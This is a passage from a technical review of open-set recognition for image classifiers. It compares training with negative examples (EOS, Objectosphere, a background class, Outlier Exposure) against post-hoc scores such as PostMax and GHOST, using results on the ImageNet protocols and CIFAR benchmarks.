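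The choice of score made a much larger difference than the choice of target. The background output alone was excellent at rejecting house numbers, but it accepted 72% of the CIFAR-100 images, compared with 55% for the top known probability. This is probably because a photograph from a neighbouring class looks enough like the known classes to keep the background output low, while the network still spreads its probability over several known classes. The two scores average 19.3% and 19.6% over the five combinations, so neither is better in general. For open-set recognition, where the unknowns tend to be neighbours of the known classes, the top known probability seems safer. Bitterwolf and colleagues also recommend it when nothing is known about the unknowns.

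They also tried putting the extra output outside the softmax, as a separate yes-or-no classifier for known against negative that shares a backbone with an ordinary classifier. Together, the two classifiers accepted 18.4% of the unknowns on average. Training them as two unconnected networks raised the share from 16.1% to 21.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 33.1% to 41.9% on CIFAR-100. Sharing a backbone thus mattered more than which target the negatives had. On CIFAR-10, sharing also improved the ordinary classifier's own softmax score, which accepted 29.3% of the unknowns instead of 53.0%, although no part of the loss trained that classifier to be less confident on negatives. There was no such benefit on CIFAR-100.

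These results fit the theory well, but they come from a lenient threshold. A system that must keep FPR at 1% needs a much stricter one, and the experiments do not cover CCR there.

### EOS against the background class on ImageNet

In the ImageNet comparisons, EOS does better than a background class. Palechor and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in three ways on each of the protocols P1, P2 and P3: with ordinary softmax on the known classes alone, with a background class, and with EOS. Bisgin and colleagues repeated the comparison two years later with more acceptance scores. The table gives the CCR on unknowns, with the highest known-class probability as the acceptance score. At an FPR of 1, CCR is closed-set accuracy. The figures come from Bisgin and colleagues, except for the 2022 background-class column.

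| Protocol | FPR | Ordinary softmax | Background class, 2022 | Background class, 2024 | EOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.01 | 0.319 | 0.342 | 0.365 | 0.408 |
| P1 | 0.1 | 0.549 | 0.519 | 0.547 | 0.667 |
| P1 | 1 | 0.678 | 0.663 | 0.666 | 0.684 |
| P2 | 0.01 | 0.189 | 0.111 | 0.147 | 0.231 |
| P2 | 0.1 | 0.440 | 0.339 | 0.397 | 0.476 |
| P2 | 1 | 0.683 | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.664 |
| P3 | 0.01 | not reached | 0.241 | 0.241 | 0.294 |
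| P3 | 0.1 | 0.540 | 0.543 | 0.549 | 0.568 |
| P3 | 1 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.775 | 0.763 |

EOS outperformed the 2024 network with a background class by 2 to 12 points on all three protocols, at both thresholds that reject any inputs. On P2, the background-class network did worse than a network trained without negatives. At an FPR of 0.01, EOS's lead was larger on test images from the negative classes, reaching 23 points on P1.

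The 2024 results are not an independent confirmation. The closed-set accuracies of the ordinary and EOS networks match those of 2022 to three decimals on every protocol, so Bisgin and colleagues seem to have reused these networks and retrained only the background class. Comparing the two sets of background-class results gives a rough idea of how much a result can change between training runs. On P2, the background-class result changed by 4 points at an FPR of 0.01 and by 6 points at 0.1, not far short of EOS's 8-point lead in each case.

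The number of training epochs matters at least as much. The table shows networks after 120 epochs. When Palechor and colleagues instead used validation data to pick the best epoch, the CCR on P1 at an FPR of 0.01 rose from 0.409 to 0.535 for EOS and from 0.342 to 0.420 for the background class. EOS still performed better on all three protocols.

Bisgin and colleagues compared EOS with the background class on unknowns, using five acceptance scores on each of P1, P2 and P3 at FPRs of 0.01 and 0.1. EOS led in 25 of the 30 comparisons, although they write that the background class was inferior "throughout". Four of the five exceptions involve the Extreme Value Machine, which models the distances between the features of different classes, and the fifth involves PROSER, which fine-tunes the network with artificial negatives. Using the largest known logit instead of the top known probability shrinks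 EOS's lead at an FPR of 0.1 from 12 points to 3 on P1, from 8 to 6 on P2 and from 2 to 0.2 on P3.

### Unequal weights on the negatives

Bisgin and colleagues name a second reason for caution, which is that the two methods did not give the negatives the same weight. Following Palechor and colleagues, they weighted each class in the background network by

N / ((C + 1) · N_c)

where N is the number of training images and N_c the number in class c. This gives every class the same total weight, with all the negatives counting as one class. They argue that the network would otherwise have learned only the negatives well, as by far the largest class. For EOS, they gave each negative the same weight as a known image.

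P1 has 69,680 negatives for training and about 1,000 images of each dog breed, so in the background network a negative counts about one seventieth as much as a picture of a dog. A negative counts one thirty-third as much as a known image on P2 and one ninety-sixth as much on P3. Together, the negatives in P1 have 0.9% of the total weight of the known images in the background network and 60% with EOS.

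An input that is equally common among P1's negatives and its dogs should have a background probability of 0.50, but with the balancing weights, an ideal network gives it 1/(1 + 70) = 0.014. The background output exceeds 0.5 only for inputs that are more than 70 times as common among the negatives as among the dogs. For less clear-cut inputs, the known classes share nearly all the probability, and the top known probability is close to that of a network trained without negatives.

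The measurements largely fit this account. The confidence figures that Palechor and colleagues report imply an average top known probability for unknowns on P1 of 0.54 with ordinary softmax, 0.48 with the background class and 0.16 with EOS. They suggest that the balancing "might have been too drastic". The score made the problem worse because it ignored the extra output. In an ideal network, the weights change the background probability but not how inputs rank by the ratio of top known probability to background probability, so a score that used the extra output would have been far less sensitive to the weights.

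Bisgin and colleagues also blame the full weight on negatives for EOS's loss of closed-set accuracy on P2 and P3, where the negatives closely resemble the known classes. Accuracy fell from 0.683 to 0.664 on P2 and from 0.777 to 0.763 on P3. The P3 result supports this explanation, because the background class, which gives negatives little weight, lost only 0.002 there. But the P2 result does not support it, because the background class lost more than EOS (0.027 in the 2024 network and 0.067 in the 2022 network), even though each negative counted only one thirty-third as much as a known image.

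It is also unclear whether a background class needs such drastic balancing. Bitterwolf and colleagues gave the negatives as much total weight as all the known classes combined, and training with a background class gave slightly higher closed-set accuracy than ordinary training. However, their negatives were general photographs, which are easier to tell from the known classes than one breed of hunting dog is from another. Bisgin and colleagues leave a weighting between the two extremes to future work.

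In the ImageNet results, EOS with full weight on the negatives beats a background class with almost no weight on them. The two could be equally good under equal conditions, but no one has tested this, so the results are better evidence about the weights than about the targets. The order also varies on these protocols, since van den Bergh and colleagues later found a background class ahead of both OE and Objectosphere.

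## The view that no negative examples are needed

EOS, Objectosphere and the background class all need training examples of inputs to reject. Another view is that researchers should train the best classifier they can on the known classes alone, then reject unfamiliar inputs with a score that makes better use of what the trained network computes.

The practical case for this view is strong. A new score works with almost any network that someone else has already trained, without further training. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *GHOST*, argue that a training method tied to one kind of network loses value when better networks replace that kind. Training without negatives also avoids the risk that a poor choice of them will damage the network.

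The main limit is that a score can use only the information kept in the network's features. If a network trained on digits gives a handwritten l the same feature vector as a 1, no score based on that vector can separate them, a point van den Bergh and colleagues make about overlapping features in general. Training on letters might have taught the network a feature that distinguishes them. The disagreement is therefore about how often training on known classes alone leaves enough information to recognise an unfamiliar input.

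### Better classifiers and better scores

Vaze and colleagues (2022) argued that a good closed-set classifier is usually enough for open-set recognition. They found a strong correlation between closed-set accuracy and open-set performance. A well-trained ordinary classifier with a simple score based on its logits could match or beat many specialised methods. Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2025), in *SpHOR*, take this to mean that many reported gains in open-set recognition came from better networks and training recipes, which also raise accuracy on known classes.

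Accuracy and open-set performance can only be expected to correlate among classifiers for the same task. In the experiments of van den Bergh and colleagues, ordinary training had a higher accuracy on P3 than on P1 (85.7% against 77.4%) but a lower AUROC with the softmax score (86.4% against 95.3%). The unknowns in P1 look much less like the known classes. If open-set performance is measured by AUOSCR, part of the correlation is automatic, because AUOSCR cannot exceed accuracy. Even a perfect correlation among networks trained without negatives would not show that training with negatives has no benefit.

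The choice of score matters too. In 2025, Wang, Vaze and Han compared twelve methods, ten of which were scores for networks that were already trained. Van den Bergh and colleagues report that magnitude-aware scores generally did best in this comparison and that Outlier Exposure did poorly at large scale. Magnitude-aware scores probably did better because softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Using the largest logit instead of the softmax score raised the AUOSCR of an ordinary network from 64.9 to 68.5 on P2 and from 90.4 to 92.5 on CIFAR+50, but lowered it by 0.2 points on P3.

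### Shaping features without negatives

Training can also aim at open-set recognition without using negatives. Adversarial Reciprocal Points Learning (ARPL), which van den Bergh and colleagues treat as the state of the art of this kind, learns a reciprocal point p_c for each known class. This point stands for everything that is not class c, and the logit for the class grows as the feature vector moves away from it:

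z_c = ||F(x) − p_c||² / M − F(x) · p_c

where M is the number of features. Suppose a network has two features and two classes, with reciprocal points at (−1, 0) and (1, 0). A feature vector of (3, 0) gives logits of 11 and −1, so the network chooses class 1 with near certainty. A feature vector at the origin gives 0.5 for both.

The rest of the loss is cross-entropy plus a penalty on known samples that lie too far from the reciprocal point of their own class:

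0.1 · max(0, ||F(x) − p_c||² / M − ρ)

Objectosphere gives the features of known samples a minimum length but no maximum. ARPL limits how far the features can go, so that the known classes occupy a bounded region. The network learns this limit, ρ, during training.

SpHOR trains the features and the classifier in separate stages. It first trains the backbone through an extra layer whose outputs all have length 1, and pulls each image's output towards a vector for its class. Another loss term keeps the class vectors at right angles to one another, which makes the network less likely to rely on features that several classes share. SpHOR then discards the extra layer, freezes the backbone and trains an ordinary classifier on the features.

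Bahavan and colleagues tested SpHOR on the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which involves distinguishing similar kinds of birds, aircraft and cars. They report that it raised AUROC by up to 5.2% and OSCR by up to 5.1%, which is some evidence that shaping features without outside negatives helps. But in place of collected negatives, SpHOR also trains on blends of two images, which Bahavan and colleagues describe as mimicking unknown classes. The target for each blend divides the probability between the two classes. An even blend of a 4 and a 9 has a target of one half for each digit, which is partway to the uniform target that EOS gives a letter.

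### PostMax

PostMax, which Cruz and colleagues introduced, works on a finished network in four steps:

1. Run the training images through the network and keep those it classifies correctly.
2. Divide the largest logit of each image by its feature norm.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for values above a threshold, to these ratios.
4. Compute the same ratio for a test image, and use the share of the fitted distribution that lies below it as the acceptance score.

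The last two steps turn the ratio into a score that resembles a probability. They keep the ratios in the same order, apart from ties outside the fitted range, so they hardly affect the OSCR curve and any improvement in it must come from the division.

If the last layer has no bias terms, dividing the logit of class c by ||F(x)|| leaves ||w_c|| · cos α_c, which depends only on the direction of the feature vector and the length of the class's weight vector. PostMax counts as magnitude-aware because it uses the norm in its calculation, but it divides by the norm to cancel the effect of feature length on the logit. The scaled score of Dhamija and colleagues instead multiplies by the norm.

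### Which networks give unknowns larger norms

Cruz and colleagues divide by the norm because they found that unknowns generally had larger norms than known samples in networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet challenge classes. For example, in ViT-H, a large vision transformer, 20 images from one class had an average norm of 3.48. They also tested 20 images from each of five collections of unknowns, all of which the network had assigned to that class, and the average norms were between 5.26 and 5.92.

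The ratio of the largest logit to the norm averaged 2.64 for the known images and between 1.49 and 1.84 for the unknowns. Multiplying the average ratio by the average norm gives a largest logit of roughly 9.2 for the known images and 8.2 to 10.0 for the unknowns. The ratios therefore separate the two groups well, which the logits alone would hardly do.

This contradicts the observation behind Objectosphere, but the networks and data were very different.

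| Study | Network | Known classes | Norms of unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhamija and colleagues | LeNet++, two features | 10 digits | Smaller |
| van den Bergh and colleagues | ResNet-50, trained from scratch | 30 to 151 ImageNet classes | Smaller |
| Cruz and colleagues | ViT-H and other large pre-trained networks | 1,000 ImageNet classes | Generally larger |

In their supplement, Cruz and colleagues suggest that the number of classes explains the difference. A network with many classes has learned many features, and an unfamiliar input can weakly activate many of them, which adds up to a strong response. This is less likely with few classes. The explanation is plausible but untested, since the networks in the table also differ in size, architecture and training.

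*COSTARR*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, disputes that any general rule exists. It cites a network where some known classes have smaller norms than the unknowns and others have larger ones, and concludes that a score should model each class separately. It also argues that PostMax's division would do harm wherever unknowns have smaller norms.

The results of van den Bergh and colleagues support that argument only in part. With ordinary networks on CIFAR+N, PostMax had an AUOSCR 1.6 to 1.8 points lower than the largest logit. On the ImageNet protocols, where the unknowns did have smaller norms, it was 0.1 points lower on P1, 0.3 higher on P2 and 1.0 higher on P3. Because the 1 that they add to the norm matters little when norms are large, the ImageNet results imply that direction alone separated known from unknown samples about as well as direction and length together.

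Tests on large networks fit Cruz and colleagues' account better. With Hiera-H, another large transformer, the largest logit had a lower AUROC than the softmax score on all seven sets of unknowns. On OpenImage-O, a set of varied photographs, the AUROC was 0.80 for the largest logit, 0.88 for softmax and 0.95 for PostMax. A score that increases with magnitude can thus do worse than softmax in a network where unknowns produce strong responses.

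None of this refutes Objectosphere, which trains the network to give unfamiliar inputs small norms. But it does make multiplying by the norm risky in a network without that training. Cruz and colleagues recommend testing first, and multiplying instead of dividing if unfamiliar inputs have smaller norms. That test requires examples of unfamiliar inputs, even if training does not.

### GHOST

GHOST, short for Gaussian Hypothesis Open-Set Technique, compares a test image with the usual features of its predicted class. For every known class, it takes the correctly classified training images and computes the mean μ_d and the standard deviation σ_d of each feature d. When a test image arrives, the network picks the class with the largest logit as usual. GHOST then adds up how far the image's features are from that class's means, measured in standard deviations, and divides the logit by the total:

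s = |F_1 − μ_1| / σ_1 + … + |F_M − μ_M| / σ_M

score = z_c / s

Suppose the predicted class has feature means of (4, 1, 0) and standard deviations of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and its weight vector is (1, 0, 0). A known image with features (5, 1, 0.1) and an unknown one with features (5, 1, 0.6) both have a logit of 5, because they differ only in the third feature, which has zero weight. PostMax barely separates them, with ratios of 0.980 and 0.974. But the third feature is almost always close to zero for this class, so 0.6 is six standard deviations from the mean. The total s is 2 for the known image and 7 for the unknown one, so their GHOST scores are 2.5 and 0.71.

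COSTARR explains why such cases could be common. A class needs small weights on features that matter only for other classes, because those features would otherwise disturb its logit. But when an unfamiliar input produces unexpected activity in those features, the small weights also keep it from affecting the logit much. COSTARR's score therefore compares both the features and the products of features and weights with the averages for the predicted class. For one class in Hiera-H, the average logit was 8.96 for known images and 8.14 for the most confident unknowns, while the average COSTARR scores were 0.65 and 0.37.

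Rabinowitz and colleagues see two advantages in GHOST's simplicity. It has no settings to tune, and a few mislabelled training images do little harm because they shift a mean and a standard deviation only slightly. Older methods fit their models to the most extreme samples of each class, so a single bad label can dominate the fit. GHOST assumes that each feature roughly follows a bell curve within a class. Rabinowitz and colleagues rely on the method's results to support this assumption and do not prove it for modern networks.

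### Gains from training and gains from the score

If training and scoring improve different things, combining them should add their gains together. Van den Bergh and colleagues tested this by combining several training methods with several scores. The table shows AUOSCR in per cent for networks trained without negatives.

| Benchmark | Cross-entropy, softmax score | ARPL, softmax score | Cross-entropy, GHOST | ARPL, GHOST |
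|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 75.6 | 76.4 | 77.1 | 77.9 |
| P2 | 64.9 | 66.1 | 69.1 | 70.1 |
| P3 | 78.1 | 78.4 | 78.8 | 79.2 |
| CIFAR+10 | 92.2 | 92.4 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| CIFAR+50 | 90.4 | 90.6 | 90.0 | 90.2 |

GHOST's effect varied widely between benchmarks, but on each one it was nearly the same whether the network was trained with cross-entropy or with ARPL. On P1 it added 1.5 points with either method. It added about 4 points on P2 and less than 1 on P3, and lowered the result by 0.4 points on CIFAR+50. Van den Bergh and colleagues conclude that training improves the classification of known classes while the score handles rejection.

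The ARPL results support this. With GHOST as the score, the AUROC of the ARPL and cross-entropy networks differed by at most 0.1 points on every ImageNet protocol. ARPL's accuracy was 0.8 to 1.4 points higher, so its higher AUOSCR came from classifying known images more accurately. This also agrees with Vaze and colleagues' advice to improve the classifier.

Still, two training methods are weak evidence for a general rule, especially since ARPL never improved AUOSCR by more than 1.2 points over cross-entropy with the same score. The networks differed so little that a score was unlikely to help one much more than the other. Where they differed more, the independence seems not to have held. ARPL trained badly with a Swin-B transformer on P2, and magnitude-aware scores recovered most of its AUROC deficit, so they helped the ARPL network more than the cross-entropy one.

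### What real negatives add

The strongest evidence against this view comes from CIFAR+N. On CIFAR+50, a network with a background class reached an AUOSCR of 96.3 with the plain softmax score, 5.9 points above cross-entropy and 5.7 above ARPL. For networks trained without negatives, changing the score added at most 2.2 points, which came from using the largest logit on CIFAR+10. The best combination without negatives on CIFAR+50, ARPL with the largest logit, reached 92.7.

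The difference is larger at a strict threshold. At an FPR of 1% on CIFAR+50, ARPL with the largest logit had a CCR of 62.1%, compared with 83.8% for the background class with softmax. At the same FPR, GHOST reduced the CCR of the cross-entropy network from 54.2% to 11.6%, although the AUOSCR barely changed.

However, negatives are unusually informative in CIFAR+N because they come from the same collection as the unknowns, while the known classes come from another. Any systematic difference between the two collections can help the network reject unknowns, whatever their class. Van den Bergh and colleagues attribute the gains partly to a large, easily exploited gap between known and unknown classes.

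On the ImageNet protocols, using a better score helped about as much as training with negatives. The AUOSCR of cross-entropy with GHOST was 0.6 points lower than that of Objectosphere with the softmax score on P1, but 1.3 points higher on P2 and 0.7 higher on P3. Compared with a background class and the softmax score, it was 0.4 points lower on P1, 0.6 higher on P2 and 1.0 higher on P3. These comparisons are biased towards the view that no negatives are needed, because only the network trained without negatives uses GHOST. A background class with GHOST did better than all three of these combinations on every protocol.

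The results are less consistent at an FPR of 1%. GHOST raised the cross-entropy network's CCR from 53.4% to 71.4% on P1 and from 21.8% to 30.3% on P2, well above Objectosphere's 64.9% and 25.1% with softmax. On P3, where the unknowns are hard to tell from the known classes, GHOST lowered the network's CCR from 21.4% to 20.1%, while Objectosphere reached 26.6%. Better scoring thus helped most when the unknowns were easier to distinguish, while training with negatives kept an advantage on difficult unknowns at a strict threshold.

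### Stand-ins for setting the threshold

A system trained without negatives still needs a threshold. One could choose it from known samples alone, for example by accepting 95% of them, but that gives no estimate of how many unknowns will get through. Cruz and colleagues therefore set PostMax's threshold with about 9,800 images of classes outside the ImageNet challenge, so their method still needs stand-ins for unknowns before use, even though it trains without negatives.

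The choice of stand-in unknowns can matter more than the choice of score. In one test with Hiera-H, Cruz and colleagues set the threshold using classes far from the known ones, then tested on unknowns much closer to them. PostMax ranked the images better than softmax (AUROC of 0.77 against 0.73) but had a lower OOSA (0.634 against 0.673).

If stand-ins are needed anyway to set a threshold, it may be better to keep the negatives for that than to train on them. Van den Bergh and colleagues set all their thresholds with validation images from the known and negative classes. With the softmax score on P2, Objectosphere had a higher AUOSCR than cross-entropy but a lower OOSA, 71.2 against 76.4. On P3 its OOSA was also lower, 75.2 against 78.2. This is probably because the Objectosphere network had already learned to reject those negative classes, so unknowns looked easier to reject than they were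 and the threshold was too lenient. The cross-entropy network had not been trained on the negative classes, just as it had not been trained on the unknowns.

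## When the negative examples do not resemble the unknowns

Among unfamiliar inputs, EOS and Objectosphere give the network targets only for the negatives in the training set. The network's response to an unknown therefore depends on how well it generalises from those negatives, which varies a great deal with the negatives chosen.

### Letters and photographs

Dhamija and colleagues found that training LeNet++ on digits with Latin letters as negatives also made it robust to CIFAR photographs, but training with CIFAR photographs as negatives did not make it robust to letters. They attributed this to letters sharing many attributes with digits, while photographs are plainly different. This fits the common experience that hard negatives, which a network easily confuses with the classes it must recognise, matter most in training.

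The photographs were an easy test, since even ordinary softmax did well on them, and the paper gives no CCRs for networks trained with photographs as negatives. Bitterwolf and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence, using general photographs as negatives and CIFAR-10 as the known classes. Outlier Exposure lowered the average acceptance rate for unknowns by more than two thirds, but it lowered the rate for CIFAR-100 images, the unknowns closest to the known classes, by only about a tenth. Negatives that were not especially close to the known classes thus helped much less against near unknowns than against distant ones.

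### Why close negatives constrain the network more

Suppose a network measures how closely the strokes in an image match those of a digit, on a scale from 0 to 1. Digits score above 0.9, letters about 0.7 and photographs about 0.1. If the negatives are photographs, the network can satisfy the loss by responding strongly to anything above a threshold of 0.5, which includes the letters. If the negatives are letters, the threshold has to be between 0.7 and 0.9, which also excludes photographs.

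A real network can also take shortcuts. MNIST digits are light strokes on an empty background, while photographs usually fill the whole frame. A network can tell them apart by the background alone, without learning anything about the shape of a digit. It would then treat a letter on an empty background as a digit.

Easy negatives also stop contributing early in training, because the gradients of EOS and the norm penalty both fade as a negative's feature vector approaches the origin. A digit network probably learns quickly to give a photograph features near the origin, but a handwritten l keeps producing a gradient as long as the network confuses it with a 1.

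However, close negatives do not always protect against distant unknowns. In the 2018 experiment with CIFAR-100 negatives, EOS did worse than ordinary softmax on house numbers, even though the softmax network rejected these more easily than the CIFAR-100 unknowns. The single-scale example leaves out this possibility. Images differ in many ways, and a network trained on negatives that resemble the known classes in one respect may learn nothing about the others.

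### Inputs far from all training data

There is also a theoretical limit. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, show that a common type of network almost always makes confident predictions far from its training data. These networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(z, 0) for an input z. Each unit is linear on either side of zero, so the whole network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives the form that such a network takes within one region, a matrix times the input plus a constant. For the feature vector this is

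F(x) = V · x + a

Now start at the zero image and move outwards in a fixed direction u, so that x = t · u with t increasing. This path can cross only a finite number of boundaries, so beyond some value of t it stays in one region for good. From there on,

F(t · u) = t · (V · u) + a

Unless V · u is exactly zero, the feature norm eventually grows in proportion to t. The logits and the differences between them normally grow too. The softmax score then approaches 1, unless two or more classes tie for the fastest growth.

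A network with one input and one feature shows why negatives near the data do not prevent this. Suppose the known samples are at x = 3, the negatives are at x = 1 and x = 5, and the feature is

F(x) = max(x − 1, 0) − 2 · max(x − 3, 0) + 1.1 · max(x − 5, 0)

The feature is 2 for the known samples and 0 for both groups of negatives, which meets the Objectosphere objective if ξ is 2 or less. But beyond x = 5 the feature has a slope of 1 − 2 + 1.1 = 0.1, so it reaches 0.2 at x = 7 and 10 at x = 105, five times its value for the known samples. If the last weight were 1 instead of 1.1, the feature would stay at 0 beyond x = 5, but the training loss would be the same.

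This limit matters much less for natural images than for data without a natural maximum, such as unscaled sensor readings, because pixel values have a maximum. In an image of 28 by 28 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, a drawing with a tenth of the pixels white has a length of about 9, and an entirely white image has a length of 28, the largest possible. *A Unified Survey* also notes that bounded inputs rule out arbitrarily high confidence.

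Confidence can still be too high within the bounds. Hein and colleagues therefore propose a training method for images that finds where the network's confidence is highest near each sampled point and lowers it there. They report that this greatly reduced confidence far from the training data while leaving test error about the same. Their method targets prediction confidence, not the feature norm. It also addresses inputs far from the training data, whereas the unknowns that cause most trouble in open-set recognition, such as letters for a digit network, are close to it.

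### Familiar negatives and new unknowns on ImageNet

The ImageNet test set includes both new images of the negative classes and images of unknown classes, so the protocols directly measure how well rejection carries over from negatives to unknowns. Palechor and colleagues found in 2022 that EOS and the background class both learned to reject the negative classes. On unknown classes, however, both fell to nearly the level of ordinary softmax, and on P2 and P3 neither was clearly better than it. They concluded that the methods were not ready for real-world use.

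Bisgin and colleagues published the figures for both groups in 2024. The table gives the CCR with the softmax score.

| Protocol | Training | Negatives, FPR 0.01 | Unknowns, FPR 0.01 | Negatives, FPR 0.1 | Unknowns, FPR 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary softmax | 0.191 | 0.319 | 0.441 | 0.549 |
| P1 | EOS | 0.605 | 0.408 | 0.684 | 0.667 |
| P2 | Ordinary softmax | 0.110 | 0.189 | 0.339 | 0.440 |
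| P2 | EOS | 0.364 | 0.231 | 0.606 | 0.476 |
| P3 | Ordinary softmax | not reached | not reached | 0.433 | 0.540 |
| P3 | EOS | 0.383 | 0.294 | 0.656 | 0.568 |

The ordinary softmax network, which never saw either group in training, rejected the unknowns more easily than the negatives on all three protocols, while EOS rejected the negatives more easily. The gap between the two EOS figures therefore understates how specific the learning was to the negatives. At an FPR of 0.1, EOS improved on ordinary softmax by 22 to 27 points on the negative classes, but on the unknown classes it gained only 12 points on P1, 4 on P2 and 3 on P3.

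The gain on P1's unknowns is smaller partly because CCR cannot exceed closed-set accuracy, which was 0.684 for EOS. EOS gained 12 of the 13 points available there, but only 3 or 4 of the 22 available on P2 and P3.

With EOS, a threshold set on the negatives can accept more unknowns than intended. At a given threshold, CCR depends only on the known samples, so for the same network, a higher CCR in the table means a more lenient threshold. On P2, EOS has a CCR of 0.606 at the threshold that accepts 10% of the negatives, but only 0.476 at the threshold that accepts 10% of the unknowns. The first threshold is therefore more lenient and accepts more than 10% of the unknowns. The same is true on P1 and P3. With ordinary softmax, a threshold that accepts 10% of the negatives accepts fewer than 10% of the unknowns.

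P1 fits the pattern from 2018. Its negatives are four-legged animals, which lie between the known dogs and the unknown trucks and tools, so a network that learns to reject wolves should also reject trucks easily. P2 fits less well. Its negatives are hunting dogs, which are closer to the known breeds than the unknown animals are, yet learning to reject them helped little with the unknowns. This is probably because every class in P2's training data is a hunting dog, so the loss requires the network to distinguish one breed from another but not a dog from a bear.

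On P3, the negatives and unknowns come from the same branches of WordNet, so they should resemble each other. The small gain on P3 suggests that general resemblance is not enough. The classes are a mixture of animals, plants and objects, so learning to reject the 97 negative classes may not help the network much in rejecting the 164 unknown ones.

None of the three protocols tests distant negatives. Both papers cite the 2018 finding as a reason to choose negatives close to the known classes, so their results cannot show whether distant ones would have done worse.

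A better score can narrow the gap between negatives and unknowns. Bisgin and colleagues applied OpenMax to the EOS networks, and it helped most on P1, where the unknowns are least like the known classes. At an FPR of 0.01, it raised the CCR on P1's unknowns from 0.408 to 0.586, close to the 0.627 on negatives. The CCR on P2's unknowns rose only from 0.231 to 0.265, and P3 saw almost no change.

### Outlier Exposure at scale

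*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024; journal version 2025), a comparison of twelve methods, found a similar contrast between small and large benchmarks. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, Outlier Exposure came close to a perfect AUROC on most of six collections of unfamiliar images, such as house numbers, textures and scenes. It often helped in open-set tests too, but less. It performed poorly on the larger benchmark, which takes all 1,000 ImageNet challenge classes as known and carefully chosen other ImageNet classes as unknown.

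They attribute the success on small benchmarks largely to the training negatives being close to the test images in feature space. They also argue that it is hard to find negatives that cover the range of unfamiliar inputs a large-scale classifier might receive. If they are right, the good results on small benchmarks partly reflect a fortunate choice of negatives.

The 2026 experiments of van den Bergh and colleagues allow a check with Objectosphere as well. The table uses AUROC because it measures rejection alone. The last column shows the share of the gap between the ordinary network's AUROC and a perfect 100 that Objectosphere closed. All figures are percentages and use the softmax score.

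| Benchmark | No negatives | OE | Objectosphere | Share of the distance made up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR+10 | 93.7 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 68 |
| CIFAR+50 | 91.6 | 98.2 | 98.3 | 80 |
| P1 | 95.3 | 98.2 | 98.6 | 70 |
| P2 | 80.1 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 25 |
| P3 | 86.4 | 87.5 | 87.8 | 10 |

The norm penalty makes little difference to this pattern. Size alone does not explain it either, because P1 shows a large gain with 116 known classes, while P2 shows a much smaller one with only 30. In P1, as in the CIFAR benchmarks, the unknowns differ clearly from the known classes.

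Van den Bergh and colleagues argue that the training target must contribute to the poor results at scale, because a background class trained on the same data did not decline as OE and Objectosphere did. But whether the background class avoids a decline depends on the score. With the softmax score on P3, its AUOSCR was 77.8, slightly below the 78.1 of a network trained without negatives. With the other four scores, its AUOSCR was 0.6 to 0.8 points higher than that network's. Its AUROC with the softmax score was only 0.1 points above that of ordinary training, a smaller gain than OE's.

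The two explanations are compatible. The overlap between negatives and unknowns limits how much a network can learn about rejecting unknowns. The training target affects how well the network uses the negatives and whether training on them harms its classification of the known classes.

### More negative classes

Using more negative classes can cover more of the possible unknowns. Van den Bergh and colleagues report that going from CIFAR+10 to CIFAR+50, which raises the number of negative classes from 10 to 50, consistently improves AUOSCR by more than 2 points. This improvement is the growth in the lead over ordinary training. OE's own AUOSCR rose only from 95.6 to 96.2, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.3 over the five trials. The AUOSCR of the network without negatives fell from 92.2 to 90.4, because the test also had 50 unknown classes instead of 10, so OE's lead grew from 3.4 to 5.8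 points.

OE's slight improvement as the test became harder is still a good sign, but it probably reflects how well the negatives covered the unknowns more than how many negatives there were. In CIFAR+50, the 50 negative classes and the 50 unknown classes together make up all of CIFAR-100, which has 20 groups of five related classes, such as five kinds of flower. If the classes were drawn at random, an unknown class would have at least one relative among the negatives 94% of the time in CIFAR+50, compared with 35% in CIFAR+10. Real applications can't count on such coverage, because nobody can collect examples of half the things a system might have to reject.

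P3 shows that having many negative classes is not enough. It has 97, nearly twice as many as CIFAR+50, yet Objectosphere gained much less on P3. A controlled test would keep the known and unknown classes fixed and vary only the number of negative classes.

### Choosing and generating negatives

A network might need fewer negatives if they are carefully chosen. Liznerski and colleagues reported in 2022 that a few well-chosen outliers can be enough in some anomaly-detection tasks. Those tasks only require the network to separate normal from abnormal images, so the finding may not apply to networks that must also distinguish many known classes.

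Other methods look for the most useful negatives during training. Wang and colleagues describe four that build on Outlier Exposure:

- ATOM picks out informative outliers and combines them with adversarial training, which alters inputs to mislead the network.
- POEM uses posterior sampling, a way of choosing under uncertainty, to learn the boundary between known and unfamiliar data.
- DAL trains on the worst unfamiliar data within a certain distance of the negatives, to allow for differences between them and real unknowns.
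- DOE perturbs features to simulate the kind of unfamiliar data on which the network would do worst.

DAL and DOE address the mismatch between negatives and unknowns most directly, since they prepare the network for data that differ from the negatives. But they prepare it only for differences that their perturbations produce. If the negatives are letters, small changes to their features may prepare the network for an unusual alphabet but perhaps not for a photograph.

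Researchers can also generate negatives from the known classes. G-OpenMax uses a generative model for this and trains a background class on the results. Another method, based on counterfactual images, generates pictures that resemble the training data but belong to none of the known classes. PROSER, which Bisgin and colleagues reimplemented for the ImageNet protocols, works inside the network:

1. Take a trained network and two images from different known classes.
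2. Mix their features from a middle layer in random proportions, β for one image and 1 − β for the other, and treat the mixture as a negative.
3. Add several background outputs and use the largest as the logit for "unknown".
4. Fine-tune the network on the known images and the mixtures. For known images, an extra loss term encourages one of the background outputs to have the second-highest logit, after the correct class.

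The table compares these artificial negatives with real ones. It gives the CCR on unknowns at an FPR of 0.1.

| Training | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 0.549 | 0.440 | 0.540 |
| Ordinary softmax, then PROSER | 0.585 | 0.474 | 0.518 |
| EOS with real negatives | 0.667 | 0.476 | 0.568 |
| EOS with real negatives, then PROSER | 0.687 | 0.502 | 0.558 |

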